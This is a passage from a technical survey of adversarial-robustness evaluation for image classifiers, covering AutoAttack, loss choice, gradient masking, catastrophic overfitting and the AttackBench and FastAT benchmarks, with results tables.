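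Croce and Hein's second change was a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. If a model multiplies all its logits by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class can come so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(margin) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

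With logits of 10, 8 and 5 for the correct class and the two next-highest classes, the margin is 2 and the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. With logits of 1,000, 800 and 500, it is still −0.4. The loss becomes positive when the model misclassifies the input. The targeted version replaces the margin with the correct class's lead over the target class, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth. If it kept the third-highest logit, the loss would be −1 whenever the target was in third place, and its gradient would be zero.

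Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step-size versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with the DLR loss. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the 43 models for APGD and for the PGD version that most often performed best.

| Loss | PGD, fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
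| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Setting the step size automatically lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it by four or five without using more queries. Most of the models on which APGD did worse than PGD had gradients so unhelpful that constant steps of 2ε, which amount to a partly random search, worked best.

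The DLR loss is useful mainly as a safeguard against large failures, and it isn't the strongest loss for every model. On these models, it was up to 21 points better than the plain margin and never more than 5 points worse. The plain margin was slightly stronger on Gao and colleagues' network, which has no unusual scaling. That network misclassified 5,219 of 10,000 test images after targeted runs with the plain margin and 5,078 after targeted runs with the DLR loss.

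### AutoAttack

In the same 2020 paper, Croce and Hein combined APGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack. It has no settings for the tester to choose, and consists of four parts:

1. APGD with cross-entropy: one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss: 100 iterations for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB): 100 iterations for each of the same nine classes.
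4. Square Attack: one run of up to 5,000 queries.

An image that one part breaks leaves the sequence, and the later parts work only on the survivors.

FAB is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it moves to a linear estimate of the boundary, but it also stays close to the original image and continues searching for smaller changes after its first success. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it can succeed where the gradient of cross-entropy has vanished. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps a change only if the model's scores show an improvement.

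Croce and Hein's results for individual models show what each part contributes. The figures are robust accuracies under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra data | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, modified training loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
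| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-10, discontinuous network | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On the first model, the targeted DLR runs would have been enough. On the second, a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported nearly 90% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. On the third, FAB was the strongest single attack. The discontinuous network's scores change in jumps, so its gradients are a poor guide. FAB broke no images on that network, while Square, usually the weakest part, did best. No part is safe on its own for every model, but the targeted DLR runs came closest, staying within 12 points of the best part on all the deterministic models. The worst shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with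 cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test published defences from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The median fall, calculated from their results, was 3.9 points, but the fall exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9% for one CIFAR-10 defence and from 64.3% to zero for one MNIST defence. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, which could explain small differences but not falls this large.

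For the one exception, AutoAttack's estimate was 52.84% and the published figure was 52.81%. The defence's developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 PGD steps, or about 72,000 queries for each surviving image. A long run of a simple attack can therefore match AutoAttack, at least on a model whose gradients aren't misleading.

Some defences add randomness, so the same image can be classified differently on different runs. For most of these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step, which takes 20 times as much computation per step. They also left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can stop them from fooling the classifier. Robust accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine tests of such defences, and by more than 10 points in seven.

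### What AutoAttack costs

Gao and colleagues timed AutoAttack and 20-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 test images, using an adversarially trained network. The attack they label simply "AutoAttack" used untargeted versions of the DLR and FAB parts. Croce and Hein's description instead matches the version with targeted runs, which Gao and colleagues list separately.

| Attack | Time | Compared with PGD | Robust accuracy |
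|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 60 s | 1 | 51.1% |
| AutoAttack, untargeted | 3,885 s | 65 | 46.4% |
| AutoAttack, targeted | 5,970 s | 100 | 46.1% |

For about 100 times the computation, the tester gets an estimate that is five points lower. The untargeted version gets most of the way there in two-thirds of the time. (Gao and colleagues also propose a cheaper substitute.)

How much longer AutoAttack takes than PGD depends on how many images survive, which varies by model. If every image survived, the two versions of AutoAttack would take 109 and 440 times as long as PGD. On a CIFAR-100 network of the same architecture, only 22.5% of the images survived, half as many as on the previous network, and the targeted version took 2,967 seconds. PGD again took 60 seconds, so the multiple was 49 instead of 100.

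Scionis and colleagues found the same pattern in July 2026, when they counted AutoAttack's queries on 30 models. The average per image was about 190 on models with no robustness and reached 7,566 on the most robust model under the ℓ2 norm. A rough calculation reproduces these averages well by assuming that AutoAttack uses 200 queries on an image if it succeeds and 9,750 if it fails. The table compares the calculation with the measured averages for five of the models under the ℓ2 norm.

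| Robust accuracy | Queries per image, measured | Queries per image, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 195 | 200 |
| 7.4% | 903 | 907 |
| 34.3% | 3,488 | 3,476 |
| 59.3% | 5,872 | 5,863 |
| 77.1% | 7,566 | 7,563 |

The 200 queries correspond to one complete APGD run, with 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Even models that the attack broke on every image needed nearly that many, which suggests that AutoAttack finishes the first run even when an image breaks immediately. The 9,750 figure best fits the measurements and is consistent with the queries used by each part of AutoAttack. A surviving image takes 200 queries in the first part, 1,800 in the second and 5,000 in the fourth. That leaves 2,750 for FAB, the third part, or about three passes for each of its 900 iterations.

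An image that survives the attack takes nearly 50 times as many queries as one that breaks in the first run. On the model with a robust accuracy of 77.1%, surviving images account for more than 99% of the queries.

Nearly 80% of the queries for an image that withstands every attack go to FAB and Square. Square contributed most to showing that the discontinuous network was vulnerable, but on the model trained with extra data, FAB and Square together lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.01 points.

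## Why does a fast attack miss inputs that a slower one breaks?

An attack can miss an adversarial example because it searches too little or because it follows misleading gradients. Extra queries allow a longer search but often don't fix misleading gradients. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) re-tested seven published defences, two of which show the difference.

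One defence combined several networks trained to differ from one another. Its developers attacked it with ten steps of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 48%, but 100 steps reduced that to zero. A second defence, defensive distillation, is a training method that Carlini and Wagner had already broken. The original test put its robust accuracy at 95%. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, was an even weaker attack with the same cross-entropy loss and left robust accuracy at 99%. Switching to a loss with a usable gradient lowered it to 1% without adding queries to a step.

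### Too little search

Fast attacks use fewer queries because they take few steps, keep the step size fixed, start from one point and aim at one wrong class. Each of these choices can make an attack miss an adversarial example.

Stopping too early is the easiest mistake to detect, because the loss is still improving when the run ends. Pintor and colleagues measure how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps, and treat the run as unfinished if that share is 1% or more. If an attack lowers the margin by 8 points in total and by 0.4 points in the last ten steps, the share is 5%, so the tester should use more steps or larger ones. A ten-step run almost always fails this check, because its last ten steps are the whole run.

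The other three savings may leave no such trace. A run that jumps back and forth over a narrow gap produces a flat curve of best losses, just like a run that has found the most damaging change available. So does a run that gets stuck short of one class when it could have reached another. Doubling the number of steps would change nothing, and the tester might conclude that the attack had converged. A shorter step, a new starting point or another target class could still succeed, but trying any of these takes another run.

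### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a defence called adversarial logit pairing. For each training image x, it computes an adversarial version x + δ and minimises

L(x) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

where L(x) is the loss on the clean image, f gives the logits, D measures how far apart the two sets of logits are, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. On ImageNet, at ε = 16/255, they reported an accuracy of 27.9% under targeted attack, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

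Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, re-evaluated the defence mainly by running the attack for longer. They first ran the defence's own test code on the released model and raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100, which already lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. The model classified only 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack reached its randomly chosen target class on 98.6%. An untargeted attack, which is easier, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

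The attack also reduced an undefended network's accuracy to near zero at this perturbation size, but in fewer steps. Logit pairing had therefore made the search longer without removing the adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the logit-paired network's surface was sometimes bumpier than the undefended network's and lower close to the image.

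The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may come from different models. Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The comparison between 20 and 100 steps doesn't have this problem, because both runs attacked the same network.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied the defence more broadly in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, along with two variants proposed with it that need less computation. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of paired unattacked images more similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3. The default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger ones took 200 steps of about 0.2.

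| Training method | Default, 1 start | Stronger, 1 start | Stronger, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, more and longer steps lowered apparent robustness by about 32 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. The number of queries grew much faster than the drop in robustness. An image that survives takes 80 queries in the first column, 400 in the second and 4 million in the third.

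Many restarts can be necessary because only a few starting points lead to an adversarial example. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single images and recorded the final loss of every run. On MNIST, a loss of 2.3 guarantees success because the correct class then has a probability of 0.1, and at least one of the nine wrong classes must have at least as much. On some images, only a small share of the runs reached that loss, so a single run would usually miss the adversarial example.

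Mosbach's group also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points, but this did not help much. SPSA left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy, even with 8,192 samples in each of 200 steps, while PGD with long steps reduced accuracy to 39.0% with 400 queries. The gradients of these models are accurate, but the loss surface has many separate peaks, which trap any attack that climbs from one point.

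A weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had a robust accuracy of 27.0% against ten steps of PGD, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training. When PGD used 400 longer steps and 100 starts, logit squeezing fell to 1.7% and adversarial training to 6.7%.

Adversarial logit pairing did better than its less computationally demanding variants. On MNIST it was about as robust as adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, more than any model trained without it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the accuracy of a model released by Kannan's group fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach's group concluded that the method may add some real robustness, but far less than its developers claimed, and could not rule out that a distorted loss surface explained part of the remaining advantage.

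### How the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes

A loss can have so small a gradient that more steps make no difference. Let z₁, …, z_K be the logits for K classes and p₁, …, p_K the corresponding probabilities. For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Separating the correct class from the rest gives

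∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i. If the model is nearly certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so both terms almost vanish.

It helps to rearrange the formula. Since 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, the gradient is also

∇L = Σ p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the direction in which that class's logit gains fastest on the correct class's, multiplied by the wrong class's probability. If one wrong class holds nearly all the remaining probability, its direction has a weight of 0.0067 when the correct class leads by 5 logits and 0.000045 when it leads by 10.

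PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't hurt it until rounding removes part of the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's logit leads by more than about 17 points. The term that would lower that logit then disappears, and the attack only raises the wrong classes' logits. When the lead exceeds roughly 100 points, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero as well. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the image doesn't change no matter how many steps the attack runs. Defensive distillation trains networks to saturate their last layer in this way. An attack that works on the logits directly avoids the problem.

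Small gradients hinder an attack more if it moves in proportion to them. One of the seven defences, which tries to detect adversarial examples, had a reported robust accuracy of 77% against 50 steps of a PGD variant that didn't rescale its gradients. When Pintor and colleagues restored the rescaling and doubled the number of steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

### Choosing a better loss

Even with a usable gradient, cross-entropy is an imperfect objective, because lowering the correct class's probability doesn't always cause an error. Suppose one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50. Only the second change fools the model, but the first has the higher cross-entropy loss (0.92 compared with 0.80), so an attack that maximizes this loss favors the first.

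Gao and colleagues measured the size of this effect on adversarially trained networks, using 20 steps of PGD per run. Their test data included SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers. The figures are attack success rates.

| Data set | Cross-entropy | Margin to the leading wrong class | Each wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27% | 49.13% | 51.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 74.55% | 76.52% |
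| SVHN | 41.89% | 45.08% | 47.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 78.78% | 81.19% | 82.97% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin costs nothing and gained between 0.9 and 3.2 points. Trying each wrong class in turn gained about two points more, but an image that survives on CIFAR-10 then needs nine runs, or 360 queries instead of 40. On CIFAR-100 it needs 99 runs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the last gain came from choosing targets and how much from simply running the attack more often, although Croce and Hein's comparison of targeted runs with restarts suggests that the targets matter. (Gao's group built their minimum-margin attack on this result.)

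Rescaling the scores, as the DLR loss does, made the attack less effective in tests on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Using the raw scores broke 143 images that the targeted DLR loss missed, and missed only 2 that it broke. Five other rescalings also did worse than the raw scores. The weakest passed each logit through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out at high values. It missed 400 images that the raw scores broke and broke only one that they missed.

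The DLR loss may have given a weaker result because an attack can raise it without getting closer to an error. In the earlier example with logits of 10, 8 and 5, the untargeted DLR loss was −0.4. If the third logit falls from 5 to 3, the loss rises to −2/7 ≈ −0.29, but the margin between the top two logits is still 2. Some of the perturbation can therefore go toward spreading the logits apart instead of shrinking the margin.

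This result comes from a single network with well-behaved gradients, and it doesn't show that the raw margin is the best loss everywhere. The DLR loss breaks defensive distillation completely, while cross-entropy leaves 99% of inputs unbroken. But cross-entropy works better on two defences that reject suspicious inputs, leaving 3% and 2% unbroken, compared with 68% and 20% for the DLR loss. In the second defence, the model gives all classes nearly equal scores for unfamiliar inputs, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes extremely small and the loss saturates.

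### Gradient masking

A vanishing gradient is one form of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker. Masking can be deliberate or a side effect of a defence that its developers believe works.

Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. One of the seven compresses every image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, and a rounded number stays the same under small changes until it jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The defence's developers avoided this problem by running DeepFool on the network without the compression step and passing the resulting images to the complete system. DeepFool was a poor choice because it stops just beyond the decision boundary, where a slight change from compression can move the image back to the correct side.

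The remedy is to run the real compressor in the forward pass and compute the backward pass as if the compressor returned its input unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works because a compressed image looks much like the original, so the gradient with respect to one reasonably approximates the gradient with respect to the other. With BPDA and an attack that continued past the boundary, robust accuracy fell from 74% to 1%.

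Other defences make the gradient noisy. One applies random transformations to each image, so that two passes give different gradients. Another, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values within the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the loss jump. An attacker can smooth out the noise by averaging the gradients from many slightly different copies of the image. This takes more computation, but using that computation for a longer run on the raw gradients wouldn't help, because the attack would still move in poor directions. Against k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradients from 2,000 noisy copies, took more steps and repaired the implementation. Together, these changes lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%.

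The PGD implementation needed fixing because it returned the last point it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Against k-winners-take-all, for 23% of the images, the attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries had the same fault.

### Testing the attack itself

*Indicators of Attack Failure* sorts these problems into six types and gives each one a check that a program can run.

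| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy | Do more queries help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Approximate the step that causes the problem | No |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Average over many copies | Only for averaging |
| Faulty implementation | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a harmless point | Return the best point of the run | No |
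| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the improvement comes in the last ten steps | Take more steps or longer ones | Yes |
| Attack on a stand-in | The result fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack | No |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss | Rarely |

The last check works because, without a size limit, an attack could turn the image into a picture of something else, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack still fails, its failure within a small limit is little evidence that the model is robust.

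The table below shows the results of the checks and remedies. Pintor and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. They tested 100 images for each defence, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
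| Random transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse group of networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Auto-PGD was sufficient for the group of networks, because the only flaw in their original test was that it was too short. On five of the other six defences, the choice of loss changed the result by 7 to 99 points, and on three of the seven, neither version of Auto-PGD came close to the corrected attack. No warning appeared for two models with sound evaluations, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps left them with robust accuracies of 0% and 48%, respectively.

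The checks take less compute than running more attacks. The noise check needs about 100 forward passes for each of ten images, and the checks for unfinished searches and discarded successes only need a record of the attack's own run. AutoAttack guards against masked gradients by running Square Attack, which can take 5,000 queries on every surviving image. But a warning only identifies the likely cause, and someone still has to approximate the unusual component or find a loss that keeps the search from getting stuck. A stronger attack may also succeed even when the checks give no warnings.

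Warnings can also be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to six more published classifiers, and Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size got stuck on at least two of ten images for every model. They called all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still have searched the small permitted region well, and the check doesn't estimate how many images the original tests missed.

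### Models trained to resist a fast attack

Adversarial training can cause the attack it uses to miss inputs that still fool the model. A model trained against FGSM can learn to resist it by becoming robust, but also by distorting the loss surface so that FGSM's single step lands on an input the model still classifies correctly.

The earlier example with one adjustable pixel value has such a surface. FGSM stepped over the adversarial examples and landed at u = 1, where the model's prediction was correct. Further training on that point would not correct the errors between the starting point and u = 1.

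Wong and colleagues identified this failure in 2020 and named it catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, while accuracy on clean images stays high. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points, which takes 1,000 queries for an image that the attack never breaks.

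| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

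When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the model never trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues suspect that this is why the training fails. A random start varies the size of the changes, but a step of 16/255 is long enough to push every value back to the edge of the permitted range, and the training fails again. Training with a random start took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for the seven-step version.

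Since PGD can miss adversarial examples too, its results alone can't prove that random-start training produces real robustness. Wong's group therefore checked small MNIST networks with the exact verification method of Tjeng and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, it confirmed a robust accuracy of 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, both within a percentage point of PGD's estimates. This rules out large-scale masking for those networks. The method was too slow for larger perturbations or CIFAR-10.

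A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained larger CIFAR-10 networks three times with each method and tested them with AutoAttack. Ordinary FGSM training at ε = 8/255 gave 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack was 61.58%. With a random start, it was 35.77% at 8/255 but 0.00% at 12/255.

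They connect the collapse to gradients that depend on only a few pixel values. To measure this, they square the sum of the absolute gradient entries and divide it by the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if a single pixel value matters and n if all n matter equally. For the gradient (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) from the discussion of FGSM, it is about 1.5 out of a possible 3. FGSM still changes all three values by the same amount, so its step points about 45 degrees away from the gradient.

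In their experiments, the measure dropped sharply just as training collapsed. That alone doesn't show which caused the other, but they also developed a training method that makes smaller changes to the less important values when the gradient is concentrated. This method avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, which supports their explanation. On CIFAR-100, with a setting chosen for CIFAR-10, training still collapsed at a late stage.

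PGD can be an unreliable test even for models that haven't collapsed. At ε = 8/255, models trained with the new method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Part of this nine-point gap may come from differences between training runs. Accuracy on clean images was 81.67% in the PGD results and 79.81% in the AutoAttack results. Random-start training had a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack, which would make no sense if both figures came from the same models.

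### What the FastAT benchmark adds

Pan and Yao (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained the same network with 21 methods, three times each, and ran both attacks on every resulting model. Most of the methods are meant to make training with one gradient step safe. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for eight methods. LIET withholds label information during training, NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs for similar images, and SSAT is another method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

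| Training method | Training time | Accuracy without attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 min | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| FGSM, random start | 32 min | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| FGSM, random start and smoother training | 30 min | 80.5% | 53.1% | 48.6% |
| LIET | 43 min | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| NuAT | 49 min | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% |
| SSAT | 35 min | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% |
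| PGD | 116 min | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 117 min | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% |

The best fast methods come within half a point of the best PGD-trained model in less than half the time, but they are less dependable on harder tasks. NuAT, the strongest fast method on CIFAR-10, had the lowest robust accuracy of all 21 on CIFAR-100, at 14.4%.

PGD overestimated robustness least for models trained on PGD. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack was 2.0 and 3.7 points for the two methods that train this way, and at least 4.4 points for each of the 19 methods that need less compute. A tester who uses only PGD would therefore tend to overrate those 19 methods. For example, SSAT beats ordinary PGD training by five points under the 50-step PGD attack but loses to it by six under AutoAttack.

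Running PGD for more steps would not have exposed SSAT's weakness. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowered its robust accuracy only from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a tester could reasonably have thought the attack had converged. AutoAttack lowered it by another 13 points. Pan and Yao don't say which of AutoAttack's four parts was responsible, but a different loss, target class or attack must have mattered more than the number of steps.

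Averaging over runs can also hide a single model with almost no robustness. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be linear near each image, had a mean robust accuracy of 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these numbers. Under 50-step PGD, the mean was 47.2% and the standard deviation was 8.8 points, which would fit two runs near 52% and one near 37%. If so, the model with about 3% accuracy under AutoAttack still had about 37% under PGD.

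Models trained with plain FGSM have a robust accuracy of 37.3% in this benchmark, whereas Mehouachi and Jabari measured zero at the same perturbation size. The two studies use different networks and training settings, and they also choose which model to test differently. Pan and Yao save the version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a separate set of images, so if training collapses halfway through, they test a version from before the collapse. This would also explain why accuracy on clean images is only 69.2%, close to the 71.1% that Wong and colleagues obtained by stopping early. The selection works only when ten steps of PGD are enough to reveal the collapse.

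## How do attacks compare when all get the same computing budget?

Comparisons between attacks often give one attack much more computation than another, as when Gao and colleagues compared AutoAttack with 20-step PGD. It is then unclear how much of a gain comes from a better method and how much from extra computation. Cinà and colleagues therefore gave every attack in *AttackBench* the same budget of 2,000 queries per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps, and compared the sizes of the changes that the attacks found.

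### The rules of the benchmark

They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. The same code used under two norms counts as two implementations. They ran the attacks against nine image classifiers. Five classify CIFAR-10 images: an undefended network, two adversarially trained networks, one with a certified defence, and one that uses k-winners-take-all, the defence whose gradients are too noisy for an ordinary attack. The other four classify ImageNet photographs, and three of those are adversarially trained. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the runs it lists add up to 650 (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet).

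The benchmark wraps each model in a program that counts queries. Once an attack has made 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns only a correct classification and a zero gradient, so any further steps achieve nothing. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change to the image, even if the attack later discards it, so faulty code does somewhat better in the benchmark than it would in ordinary use.

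Cinà and colleagues generally kept each attack's default settings. The main exception was the Carlini and Wagner attack, which in most versions takes 10,000 steps for each weight c it tries. They shortened it so the whole search over c fits into 2,000 queries.

To compare fixed-size attacks with minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-size attack at ten values of ε for every image, using a search to choose the values. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until both have occurred, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If an attack can succeed on an image only at 5/255 or more, the search tries 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and its six remaining runs narrow the range between 4/255 and 8/255 to about 0.06/255.

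The ten runs share a budget of 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200, or 100 gradient steps. A tester interested in a single ε could use all 2,000 on it. The benchmark therefore understates what fixed-size attacks can do in their usual role.

### The optimality score

Each attack produces a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and the area under the curve is smaller if the attack finds smaller changes. The benchmark compares this area with that of an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the perturbation size at which the best attack has broken every image, A the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best attack's curve. The optimality score is

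(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds leaves robust accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1.

If the model classifies every image correctly, the area is simply the average distance at which the images break, with ε₀ standing in for a failure. Here is an example with four images, where ε₀ is 4:

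| Image | Smallest known change | Change found by the attack | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | none | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | – | 2.875 |

The score is (4 − 2.875) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.75. Missing the third image lowers the score only twice as much as overshooting on the second, because the third image's nearest known adversarial example was already close to ε₀. The benchmark averages an attack's scores over the models and reports the result out of 100.

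An attack can score highly despite errors at the perturbation sizes testers use, because the score gives equal weight to every size up to ε₀. The most robust image determines ε₀. On one of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the ℓ∞ curves extend to about 0.25, eight times the usual limit of 8/255.

The published scores also seem too high for attacks that often fail. On the same network, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass per image and failed on every image. Its score should be 0, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 63.2.

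### What speed costs

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. It shows the best version of each leading attack (PGD, PDPGD and the two forms of APGD) and the worst version of each of the others, as the paper's main tables do. The query counts are averages over the five models, and the times match those for the slowest model.

| Attack | Queries per image | Time | Optimality score |
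|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 | 8 s | 62.9 |
| DeepFool | 257 | 64 s | 46.8 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 941 | 139 s | 32.0 |
| PGD | 1,990 | 282 s | 93.2 |
| PDPGD | 1,984 | 285 s | 90.8 |
| APGD, targeted | 1,213 | 626 s | 97.6 |
| APGD, untargeted | 1,530 | 712 s | 97.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1,961 | 2,314 s | 62.5 |

Targeted APGD scored 35 points higher than FGSM but took almost 80 times as long. PGD achieved most of that gain in less than half of APGD's time. The Carlini and Wagner attack took the longest and scored no better than FGSM.

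Much of the difference in time comes from software, though. A second version of targeted APGD, from the AdvLib library, averaged 96.8 over the same five models and took at most 223 seconds. The times seem to be for a batch of 128 images. AdvLib is the only one of the libraries whose fixed-size attacks accept a different ε for each image in a batch, which probably makes the search over ε much quicker. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, PGD and untargeted APGD both took 10.0 seconds.

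The figures for the Carlini and Wagner attack are misleading for the same reason. AdvLib's version scored about the same, 63.0, but took at most 265 seconds. That average also masks a range from 0.6 on one adversarially trained network to 94.9 on the other. Carlini and Wagner developed the attack mainly for the ℓ2 norm. Under that norm, Foolbox's version scored 95.8 on the undefended network and 94.4 on one of the adversarially trained ones, taking about 210 seconds on each.

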